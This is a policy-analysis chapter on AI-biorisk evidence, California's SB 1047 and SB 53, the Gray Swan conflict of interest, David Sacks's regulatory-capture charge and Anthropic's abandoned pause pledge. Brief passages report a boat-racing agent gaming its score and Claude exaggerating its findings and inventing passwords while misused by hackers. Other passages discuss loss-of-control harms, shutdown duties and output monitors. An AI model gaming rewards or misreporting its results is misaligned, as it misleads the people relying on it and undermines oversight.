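In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, including systems that monitor its answers and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI adopted comparable safeguards that summer. Both companies called the step a precaution. They had not shown that their models could give this much help, but could no longer rule it out.

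Anthropic's tests of its own models partly explain the decision. In March 2025 it reported that novices wrote somewhat better bioweapons plans with its model, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail. Later that year it found that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In 2026, similar experts earned 64 per cent of the available marks with Claude Mythos Preview and 37 per cent without it, though their best plans were still not fully workable.

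| Study | Participants | Task | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams of researchers | Written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written answers | Slightly higher scores, inconclusive |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Biologists with doctorates | Written answers | Scores 1.97 times as high |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% without AI |
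| Anthropic, 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Written answers | 64% of marks, against 37% without AI |

The tasks differ too much for the table alone to show a trend, but the larger effects come from written work by trained people. How dangerous these effects are depends on the blogger's second question, whether a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers. No published trial has tested trained biologists in the laboratory with and without AI, though AI may help them most. The answer could also change as AI agents begin to operate specialised biological software. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects this within a few years, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that most such software is already open and lacks safeguards.

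The safeguards are also modest evidence of sincere motives. They cost money and can block legitimate biologists, and a company that cared only about discrediting open competitors would have had less reason to restrict its own product. The evidence is only modest because the safeguards also make open models look reckless by comparison.

### Evidence or audience

In 2023 the shift to biological weapons had more to do with the audience than with the published evidence. Amodei said openly that existential risk was hard to turn into policy, and the experiments published by then could not measure uplift. But he had private test results, and he ranked dangers by how soon and how severe they would be, which is an ordinary way to set priorities. Someone who believed in both dangers could also have chosen to emphasize biological weapons. He continued to affirm existential risk when he added the nearer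 one, and he told his listeners how he thought the two were connected.

By 2025 the case for concern about biological weapons rested more on evidence. Developers tightened safeguards after running their own tests, which supported concern about trained people more than the dominant fear of 2023, that novices would suddenly be able to start an epidemic. Advocates who still open with the risk from novices should mention the trial.

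The critics' complaint about open models is stronger. Some advocates cited experiments without comparison groups as evidence for restrictions, though those experiments could never have shown that open models were safe. However, advocates did not hide their wish to restrict open models, and the danger would be greater for models whose safeguards users can remove.

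## California's SB 1047 and the Gray Swan dispute

In 2024, the debate over California's SB 1047 combined the arguments over biological weapons, open models and regulatory capture. State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. The State Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly approved it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

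Three nonprofits sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped Wiener develop and promote it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Critics said the bill passed off fear of extinction as ordinary safety law and would cripple start-ups and open models. They also said the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, stood to profit through Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded. Some claims about the bill stopped being true as Wiener repeatedly amended it.

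### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered an AI model only if its training took more than 10^26 calculations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that adapted (fine-tuned) somebody else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the calculation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise with inflation.

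The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety protocol describing the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. No official had to approve a model in advance, so the bill was milder than the licence Sam Altman had proposed to the US Senate.

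The bill named three critical harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

A fourth clause added other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The early experiments on chatbots and biological weapons had not compared chatbots with other sources of information.

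If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For computing power that cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

### Extinction and the text

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected to the bill in a letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She accused it of addressing "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She also noted that AI fell under her committee's jurisdiction, which gave her an institutional reason to want Congress to act instead. Her complaint was about priorities. Critics turn it into a bait-and-switch charge when they add that one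 of the sponsors was known for warning of extinction and conclude that the talk of weapons and cyberattacks was a cover.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that whatever people thought of "Terminator" risks, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". He said the bill addressed tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on the electric grid or the banks. He also denied that it crowded out attention to present harms, since California legislators consider such measures one at a time. He listed nine other AI bills then before them, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions, and said some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those bills too.

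His letter to Lofgren accurately described two of the three harms named in the bill but left out the third, in which a model causes mass casualties while acting on its own. That is a loss-of-control scenario, even if the damage falls far short of extinction. The duties to be able to shut a model down and to report one that acted without a user's request also make the most sense as precautions against losing control.

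She could have learned this from the legislature's own documents. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with a letter from AI company employees warning of "human extinction", then called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. The committee was not speaking for Wiener, but its analysis was a public record written for the legislators who had to vote. The Center for AI Safety had also published its extinction statement a year earlier. Wiener can be faulted for a selective summary, but the record does not show concealment.

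### Start-ups and open models

The loudest opponents were two companies that invest in start-ups. Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill, which more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), set up a website, stopsb1047.com, that offered voters a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a letter to Wiener, the firm disclosed that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

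Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill then required a company officer to certify its risk assessment under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, correctly replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so a mistaken prediction would not count. a16z's lawyers largely conceded the point but argued that officers would still have to swear to vague judgements about the size of hypothetical disasters, which would make companies timid. This was a reasonable criticism of a badly chosen clause, but Y Combinator's claim was false. The final bill required a signed statement without the threat of perjury.

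a16z also said that the bill reached start-ups because it covered fine-tuning whatever the cost. On this point the firm was right when it wrote on 2 August. Wiener had said that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million, although elsewhere in the same letter he mentioned heavy fine-tuning. The committee's summary in June listed a computing threshold for fine-tuned models but no minimum cost, and the $10 million floor was a later addition.

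The firm had weaker support for its prediction that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 calculations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and the companies had trained these models from scratch. The threshold for training from scratch was 10^26 calculations, which Wiener said no publicly released model had reached.

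a16z also cited Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, as a reason why coverage would spread. With a fixed dollar minimum, cheaper computing has the opposite effect. If 10^26 calculations cost $100 million today and the price halves, the same training run costs $50 million and escapes the bill. Coverage could still spread if start-ups spent much more on each model, and a16z said that several of its companies had already raised well over $100 million. Raising that much is different from spending it all on the computing power for one model, though.

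The complaint about open models is harder to dismiss. Opponents called the shutdown duty a "kill switch" that would amount to a ban on open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener replied that the duty had always applied only to models within the developer's control and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. But the earlier wording was looser than he implied. In the committee's June summary, the words "controlled by a developer" limited the duty for modified copies but not for the original model. The final text limited it for both.

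In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that a16z knew better, and he makes a similar case against its claim that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be dangerous. The bill's text at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. An earlier version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, included a determination that a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous capabilities. a16z's claim exaggerated that standard too, but had some basis in it.

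Even the bill's final text would have burdened open release. A developer's tests would have had to account for what other people might do to the model afterwards, including removing its safeguards. A company that published its model would have had to judge that risk beforehand, because it could not recall the model later. LeCun opposed the bill, and his employer, Meta, might reasonably have stopped publishing its largest models, which would have hurt the small firms that relied on them. Supporters could reply that a safety law should treat a model differently if nobody can recall it.

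### Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had co-founded the company. Mike Solana, who founded the news site, had worked for the venture capital firm Founders Fund and had friends among the bill's opponents. But the report's main facts were correct. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. The bill required outside audits, and Gray Swan sold tools for testing the safety of AI models.

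Pirate Wires argued that he could benefit in two ways. Companies might buy Gray Swan's products to comply with the law, and if its methods became the norm, he would have had a large say over which models counted as safe. It also claimed that the Center's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, then the lobbying arm's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast that it gave technical advice and that Wiener's office made the final decisions. Calvin was defending his employer's work, but Wiener did make the first approach, contacting the Center about AI regulation before it set up its lobbying arm, as an editor's note later clarified.

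Hendrycks replied on X on 17 July that the bill required the kind of audit an accounting firm performs, which checks whether a company followed its own protocol. He said these audits did not judge whether the company's tests were good enough, and that Gray Swan did not intend to offer them. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on the bill and would never be a compliance auditor. It also said Hendrycks would give up his whole stake and remain as an unpaid adviser to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict".

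Gray Swan's denial was narrower than the accusation. Pirate Wires had already pointed out that an accounting firm would need data from a testing tool like Gray Swan's Shade. The bill also required developers to carry out tests, separately from the audits. Gray Swan could therefore have gained customers from the law without auditing anyone. The market would have been small at first, since only a handful of companies could spend $100 million on a model, but those companies were rich and other developers might have copied them.

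The order of events is mixed evidence. Hendrycks testified for the bill before the Assembly's Judiciary Committee on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan's launch, while the company was still operating in secret. Members of the public who heard him had no ordinary way to learn that he part-owned a company in the field. He may have told Wiener's office, but a private disclosure would not have informed them. On the other hand, the Assembly privacy committee's June analysis listed mandatory audits, to begin in 2028, among the committee's own amendments. If that account is complete, the clause that caused most of the suspicion did not come from Hendrycks's organisation, although a sponsor could have suggested it privately. The final bill brought the audits forward to 2026, which would have made his stake more valuable if he had kept it.

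Hendrycks had been more careful when he became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023. According to TIME, he took a salary of $1 and no shares to avoid conflicts of interest. He should have seen that holding shares in a testing company while campaigning for a law that required testing posed the same problem. The fair criticism is that he had a real conflict of interest, did not disclose it publicly before he testified, and dealt with it only after critics had found it.

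That criticism doesn't establish that Hendrycks was motivated by money. His alarm about AI was public before the bill existed, and his organisation continued to campaign for the bill after he had given up the shares. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, estimated on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the shares were worth about $20 million. Any valuation of a company that had just launched is uncertain, but if this one is roughly right, Hendrycks had a great deal to gain from the bill and gave it up to protect the bill's reputation. Someone motivated by money would more likely have kept the shares and left the lobbying to others. His choice doesn't show what he would have done if nobody had noticed the shares, so advocates should disclose such interests before anyone asks.

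In November, Fortune (2024) was still reporting the accusation and Hendrycks's decision to divest. a16z had far more money at stake in the bill than he did, but its readers knew about its financial interest.

### What the companies wanted

Most of the leading AI companies opposed the bill, which counts against the charge that it was a scheme to protect them from competition. OpenAI mentioned in its letter to Wiener that other AI laboratories opposed the bill too. So did the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which represent large technology companies among others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the governor for a veto a week before the final vote (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

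a16z's own letter contains the best evidence against the capture theory. It said that the compliance rules would handicap start-ups "to the benefit of big tech", but it also said that "nearly every major developer and investor" in AI had concerns about the bill. Large companies do sometimes misjudge their interests. It is still hard to believe that nearly all of them would fight a rule designed to enrich them.

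Anthropic is the most plausible bootlegger, since it eventually came close to supporting the bill. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly that it did not support the current version and would commit to supporting the bill only if legislators made all the changes it wanted. The table compares its main requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another state agency took over some of its powers |
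| Punish companies mainly after a catastrophe | Main fines limited to harm or imminent danger, but earlier court orders still possible |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Dropped |
| Drop references to perjury | Dropped from the compliance statement |
| Set a minimum cost for fine-tuning | $10 million |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |
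| Drop the open-ended fourth category of harm | Kept |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The company stopped well short of endorsing the bill and still worried that state officials might set unreasonable conditions for audits. It urged Newsom to keep enforcement narrow if he signed.

None of these requests would have made it harder for a small company to compete with Anthropic, and the minimum cost for fine-tuning would have made it easier. Stigler's account of entry control implies that a company using safety rules to keep newcomers out would have asked for changes that made competing harder. Anthropic did stand to gain from the bill because it already had a written safety policy much like the one the law would require. It said that some competitors had no such policy and others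 were vague about theirs. The bill would have cost those competitors more than it cost Anthropic. A former congressional staffer had described this motive for supporting regulation to Wei and colleagues, but the competitors here were large companies that could afford the expense.

The letters also fit the wider meaning of capture, in which industry weakens a rule. A company the bill would regulate obtained several changes that made it less burdensome. Some, such as removing the perjury clause, were improvements anyone might have wanted. Even critics in Congress acknowledged that the August amendments had added flexibility and clarity, although the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still found substantial problems with the bill. Other changes, such as the reduced power to act before harm occurs, more clearly favored the companies.

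Musk backed the bill although it would have covered xAI. *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) notes that he had pledged to leave California. Moving would not have exempted xAI if Wiener was right that the law would cover any developer that did business in the state. Hendrycks was advising xAI at the time, but that hardly suggests a plot to shield the company, because the bill gave it no advantage over OpenAI or Google.

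### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) called SB 1047 "well-intentioned" and did not accuse its supporters of bad faith. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether a system was used in a dangerous setting or to make critical decisions. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

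Newsom's complaint that the bill would miss small models conflicts with the argument of start-up investors such as a16z, which feared that it would reach small developers. A law that followed his reasoning could burden many more companies than SB 1047 would have. He was right that size is a crude measure of danger, though with a threshold based on cost, a small company can know in advance that it is exempt.

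Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before regulating AI. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act, provided it rested on evidence. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous month. Those bills are further evidence against Lofgren's suggestion that concern about catastrophe had displaced concern about present harms, at least in Sacramento.

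Industry pressure may still have influenced Newsom. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and CalChamber (2024) thanked him for the veto. If lobbying decided the veto, it benefited the companies and investors who wanted no bill. SB 53, the state law that followed in 2025, dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, along with much else that the industry had fought.

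## David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic stopped short of endorsing SB 1047 in 2024, but on 8 September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the narrower California bill that followed. Five weeks later David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Much of his accusation concerns bills, votes and dates, so anyone can check it against the public record. Critics have a better case when they point to Anthropic's changing promises about its own conduct.

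### Clark's essay and the replies

Sacks was answering Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. On 13 October, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) published a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared the public to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature", and some people are spending a great deal of money to convince everyone that it is only a tool.

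Clark gave several reasons for his fear. Developers grow these systems more than they design them, and learn what a system can do by testing it afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, showed more signs of "situational awareness", meaning that it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. AI systems were also starting to write parts of the code for their successors. Clark recalled a video-game experiment that he and Dario Amodei had described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. An AI system steering a boat learned to circle, crash and catch fire because this scored more points than finishing the race. He thought a language model trained to be helpful could go wrong in the same way.

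Clark's proposals were mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, monitor their products for harm to mental health and children, and publish details about systems whose goals go wrong. He did give Sacks's accusation some support by writing that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which, taken alone, reads like a plan to exploit a scare. But he went on to say that some crisis would surely come and that disclosure rules should exist before it did. He also told his audience to spend less time convincing people of particular dangers and more time listening to them.

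Clark's language is easier to fault. He said he was "sure" that the pile of clothes was coming to life, while a note above the talk explained that his views did not depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware. A listener could easily have missed that distinction. But the boat experiment shows that he and Amodei were worrying about this problem more than four years before they founded Anthropic, so they probably did not invent the fear to protect the company.

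Sacks replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy and wrote that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described White House frustration that had been building for months. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

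Others joined the dispute but did not settle it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that Greylock had invested in it. Sacks, also a venture capitalist with AI investments, answered by attacking Hoffman's political spending against Trump. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Amodei (2025) gave the only detailed reply on 21 October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*.

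### Who was behind the state bills

State legislatures considered 1,136 AI bills in 2025, up from 635 the year before, and 136 became law, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. Nearly half of the new laws, 65, dealt with deepfakes, and only 26 placed duties on private companies that build or use AI. Most of those 26 covered a single industry or use, such as health insurers' decisions about treatment or companion chatbots. SB 53 was the only one aimed at catastrophes caused by the most advanced models.

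A narrower count gives a similar result. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private AI companies. It classed 2.9 per cent as concerning frontier or foundation models and 5.4 per cent as concerning "AI safety". Even if Anthropic had inspired every bill in both groups, more than nine-tenths of the bills would need another explanation. Democrats introduced over three-quarters of the bills, but Republicans introduced nearly 41 per cent of those that became law, often on government use of AI or on protecting companies from liability. One company's lobbying is unlikely to have produced that mixture.

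PYMNTS reported a simpler explanation from Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures. She said a key driver was the lack of movement in Congress, and that many states had passed data privacy laws for the same reason.

Krishnan's complaint about California shows a weakness in counting bills. Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in the state, so one California law can affect the industry more than dozens of laws about deepfakes. The extent of Anthropic's involvement in SB 53 is therefore a better test of Sacks's claim.

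State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. In July he rewrote it to follow recommendations from a group of experts Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Three nonprofits, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the rewritten version 10 to 0 in July, according to its *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic did not endorse the bill until eight months after its introduction and three days after its last amendment. The Assembly then passed it 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

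Amodei says, however, that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption for start-ups, so it was trying to shape such rules before it backed this bill. It was also the first large AI company to support the bill, which may have reassured a governor who had vetoed the previous one. That makes Anthropic an influential supporter of one important law, which falls far short of being "principally responsible" for a national wave of legislation.

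Anthropic's record in New York also counts against Sacks's accusation. In June 2025 TechCrunch reported that Clark had complained that the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier developers, was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk. The bill's author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to small companies. If Anthropic had wanted to drive up its smaller competitors' costs, it would have had no reason to raise that objection.

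### What SB 53 demands of a start-up

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies companies by computing power and then by revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. A start-up that adapts another company's model falls outside both groups unless it uses that much computing power itself. This avoids much of the dispute over fine-tuning that surrounded SB 1047.

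| Duty | Above 10^26 calculations, revenue above $500 million | Above 10^26 calculations, lower revenue | No model above 10^26 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Yes, with summaries of catastrophic risk | Yes, basic facts only | No |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes | No |
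| Fines under the main penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None |

Amodei wrote that the law exempts any company with revenue below $500 million and so applies only to the very largest. This slightly overstates the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, report critical incidents within 15 days, and not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. Publishing those facts is a small expense for a company that can afford to train such a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the law covered about five to eight companies.

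The revenue test exempts the firms that a cartel would want to stop. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train a model to rival Anthropic's without facing the law's heaviest duties, as long as its sales were still low. The law also requires no licence, so officials cannot keep a newcomer out by refusing one. Because the revenue threshold is so high, the unequal compliance costs that Andreessen feared hardly arise.

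Anthropic was not solely responsible for this. According to the committee's analysis, the threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million to address the concerns of opponents, who also got independent audits removed and the maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million. Two business associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, and three others, including TechNet, opposed it unless it was amended further. Anthropic's support for the bill was therefore unusual in its industry.

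In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) called the computing threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. A suspicious competitor would notice that a lower threshold could bring in smaller companies. California's Department of Technology must now review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them, and the law directs the department to keep the heavier duties aimed at "well-resourced" developers. Sacks would have a stronger case if Anthropic later asked for a lower revenue threshold.

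Amodei's other defence was weaker. He said that harming start-ups made no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. But these customers build products on Claude, and a company could profit from them while keeping out the few start-ups that train rival models. The better defence is that SB 53 barely affects either kind of start-up.

### The ten-year bar on state laws

Sacks could have made a stronger complaint about state laws than the one he posted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget bill that included a ten-year bar on states enforcing most of their own AI laws. Anthropic opposed the bar, and so helped preserve every state's freedom to regulate AI, including through laws that might burden start-ups far more than SB 53 does.

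In the *New York Times* in June, months before Sacks's accusation, Amodei argued that a ten-year freeze on state AI laws was too blunt because AI was changing so fast, and that Congress was offering nothing to replace the laws it would block. He proposed a federal rule requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and accepted that it could then override state laws. His October statement made the same argument. His willingness to see state laws overridden is evidence against the charge that Anthropic wanted a patchwork of state rules to wear down its competitors.

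The Senate removed the bar on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Amodei cited the vote as proof that his position was widely shared, but the margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the bar's leading champion, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, many Republican governors and state officials had campaigned against the bar for their own reasons, so Anthropic was one of many opponents.

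State legislatures have also been more cautious than the word "frenzy" implies. According to Gluck and colleagues, no state passed a new broad law in 2025 on "high-risk" AI, which makes important decisions about people's jobs or loans. Colorado, which had passed one in 2024, postponed it until June 2026. Companies that operate in several states do have to follow different rules on chatbots and health care, which is a real cost for a small firm. But Anthropic also said it preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

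Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture therefore fails if the term is used in Stigler's sense. Anthropic did not write most of the state bills, and the law it supported does not keep newcomers out. It also proposed replacing state laws with a federal rule. By its own account, SB 53 would formalise what it already did, so it stood to gain an advantage over large competitors that disclosed less, as it had with SB 1047. Anthropic admitted this when it praised the law for creating "a level playing field".

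Anthropic's stand also strained its relations with the Trump administration. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei was meeting administration officials in December to repair them. A week after those meetings, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic might have judged its reputation for caution worth the strain, since some customers prefer to buy from a careful company. But a firm hoping to capture a federal regulator would normally try to stay on good terms with the president who appoints the regulator's head.

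### Huang and LeCun

Two other people made similar charges that year. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Amodei had recently predicted that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. According to Huang, Amodei believed that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang said that AI should instead be developed in the open.

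Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build safe AI, and that he wanted disclosure rules for every developer, including Anthropic. On a podcast that summer, Amodei called Huang's claim an outrageous lie. Huang did not produce a quotation to support it. He was exaggerating Anthropic's actual view that if powerful AI is coming anyway, cautious companies should be among the leaders. That view is self-serving, but it does not imply that competitors should stop. Huang also had money at stake, because Anthropic was lobbying for tighter controls on the chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China.

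LeCun's charge came in November, after Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic said AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that a few of the intrusions had succeeded. Senator Chris Murphy responded with alarm and called for regulation. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", and added that they were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence".

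There were reasons to doubt the report. Security researchers complained that it lacked the technical details, such as the attackers' IP addresses, that would let others confirm the attack. Anthropic also had to correct a sentence that greatly overstated how fast the AI sent requests. But a propagandist would probably have left out the report's disclosure that Claude often exaggerated its findings to the hackers and sometimes invented passwords, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

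The claim about open models is much weaker. The hackers had misused Anthropic's own closed model, so the incident showed that a company can fail to stop abuse of a system it controls, which doesn't help the case for closed models. The report recommended better safeguards, more sharing of information about threats and more use of AI in defence, but it did not ask for restrictions on open models. LeCun could fairly have pointed out that Amodei warned the Senate about open release in 2023, but that testimony doesn't show why Anthropic published the report in 2025.

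### The promise to pause

Critics have a stronger case when they point to Anthropic's promises about its own behaviour. In March 2023 the company published its views on safety, saying that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It explained that it had kept the first version of Claude from the public in 2022 and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Some people in AI safety circles took this, together with private assurances they remembered, as a promise not to push the frontier forward, though the published statement was vaguer.

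A month later, however, TechCrunch described a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. In March 2024, it released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat its rivals on most common tests.

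Anthropic could defend both statements by saying that it meant to be among the leaders without speeding up the race. But a company that overtakes its rivals gives them a reason to speed up, and an investor reading about a decisive lead would not have expected restraint, so the public statement was at best incomplete. This is the closest thing to a bait-and-switch in Anthropic's record, because the company described a more aggressive plan to investors than to the public.

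The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was more definite. It set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. The policy always had exceptions, though most people remembered only the promise to pause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, and from October 2024 the company also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection.

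Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that judging whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved harder than expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company could not achieve the strongest safeguards without wider cooperation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

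Measurement did turn out to be difficult, and the politics did change. In 2023 it was reasonable to hope that governments would turn voluntary policies into law, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar policies. By 2026 Congress had passed no such law, and the White House was attacking the states that tried. The argument about competitors is less convincing, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. It had promised to stop even though they might not, and the promise mattered only if Anthropic would keep it when stopping would hurt the company.

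Anthropic had also described this danger a few months earlier, when it endorsed SB 53 and warned that without the law, laboratories could face growing incentives to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". SB 53 was in force by the time Anthropic weakened its pause commitment, but it could not have prevented the change. The law allows penalties for a developer that breaks its published safety framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

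Left-wing critics have a better argument than Sacks does. Birhane and colleagues count industry influence that weakens rules as "capture," and Anthropic supported a law that lets each company decide what its safety framework promises. But Anthropic had asked for more detailed disclosure than the law requires, which a company content with weak rules would have had little reason to do.

By the five questions, Anthropic's reversal on pausing is a real inconsistency, because the same company made both statements and they conflict on what it would do if it fell behind on safety while competitors kept going. It isn't a bait-and-switch, since Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, and no published evidence shows that it planned in 2023 to abandon the promise. A milder charge of opportunism is more convincing, because the pledge helped Anthropic win the trust of employees and officials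 for more than two years, and the company gave it up without ever announcing a pause under it.

The change to Anthropic's scaling policy does not support Sacks's accusation that the company wanted burdensome rules, because Anthropic loosened its own obligations, as its competitors would have done in its place. Legislators who had accepted the policy as a substitute for law have more reason to object, because Anthropic could change it without their consent.

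## Campaigning on children, jobs and data centres

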